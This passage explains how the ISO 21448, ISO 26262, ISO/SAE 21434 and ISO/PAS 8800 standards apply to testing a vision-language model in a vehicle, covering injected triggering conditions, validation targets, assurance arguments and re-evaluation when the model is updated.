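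In the standard, a performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and a triggering condition is the circumstance that activates it. If a VLM misses a pedestrian in heavy spray, the weak perception is the insufficiency and the spray is the triggering condition. The developer has to identify both, evaluate the vehicle's response, and change or restrict the function if the risk is too high. Separate parts of the standard cover verifying the sensing, planning, actuation and integrated system.

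ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of a verification measure. Replacing the image with one that shows spray or a blocked lens fits that description well. If the sensor state is held fixed, the test shows whether a perception error affects the final action.

Some of the other injected faults fall under different standards. ISO 26262 covers a radar that goes silent because of an electronic failure, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers a forged message that exploits a security weakness. A single results table can supply evidence for all three standards, but the developer should label each row with the kind of cause.

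ISO 21448 leaves the required amount of testing to the developer. One of its example validation targets is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour. The developer has to justify Y, or a bound such as 1 in 1,000, from an acceptable level of risk.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to AI components. It covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism, which would include a VLM that can slow a car.

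According to ISO, the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead describes how to build an assurance argument for a particular project, using evidence to support the claim that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Injected miscounts can show that one kind of wrong output doesn't lead to a dangerous action. Measuring how often the VLM miscounts requires separate tests on the system's own cameras.

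Injection tests also cover only the conditions somebody thought of. ISO 21448 requires a separate evaluation of unknown scenarios. Long-term road testing and monitoring in operation can reveal some of these scenarios. Disagreements between the VLM and a working sensor are good candidates for new test cases.

ISO lists both documents as due for revision, so a developer should check which edition applies. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument during operation, and a new version of the VLM is a clear reason to do one. The tester must then repeat the image swaps. The tests with injected descriptions remain valid if the rest of the system is unchanged, because they did not use the VLM.
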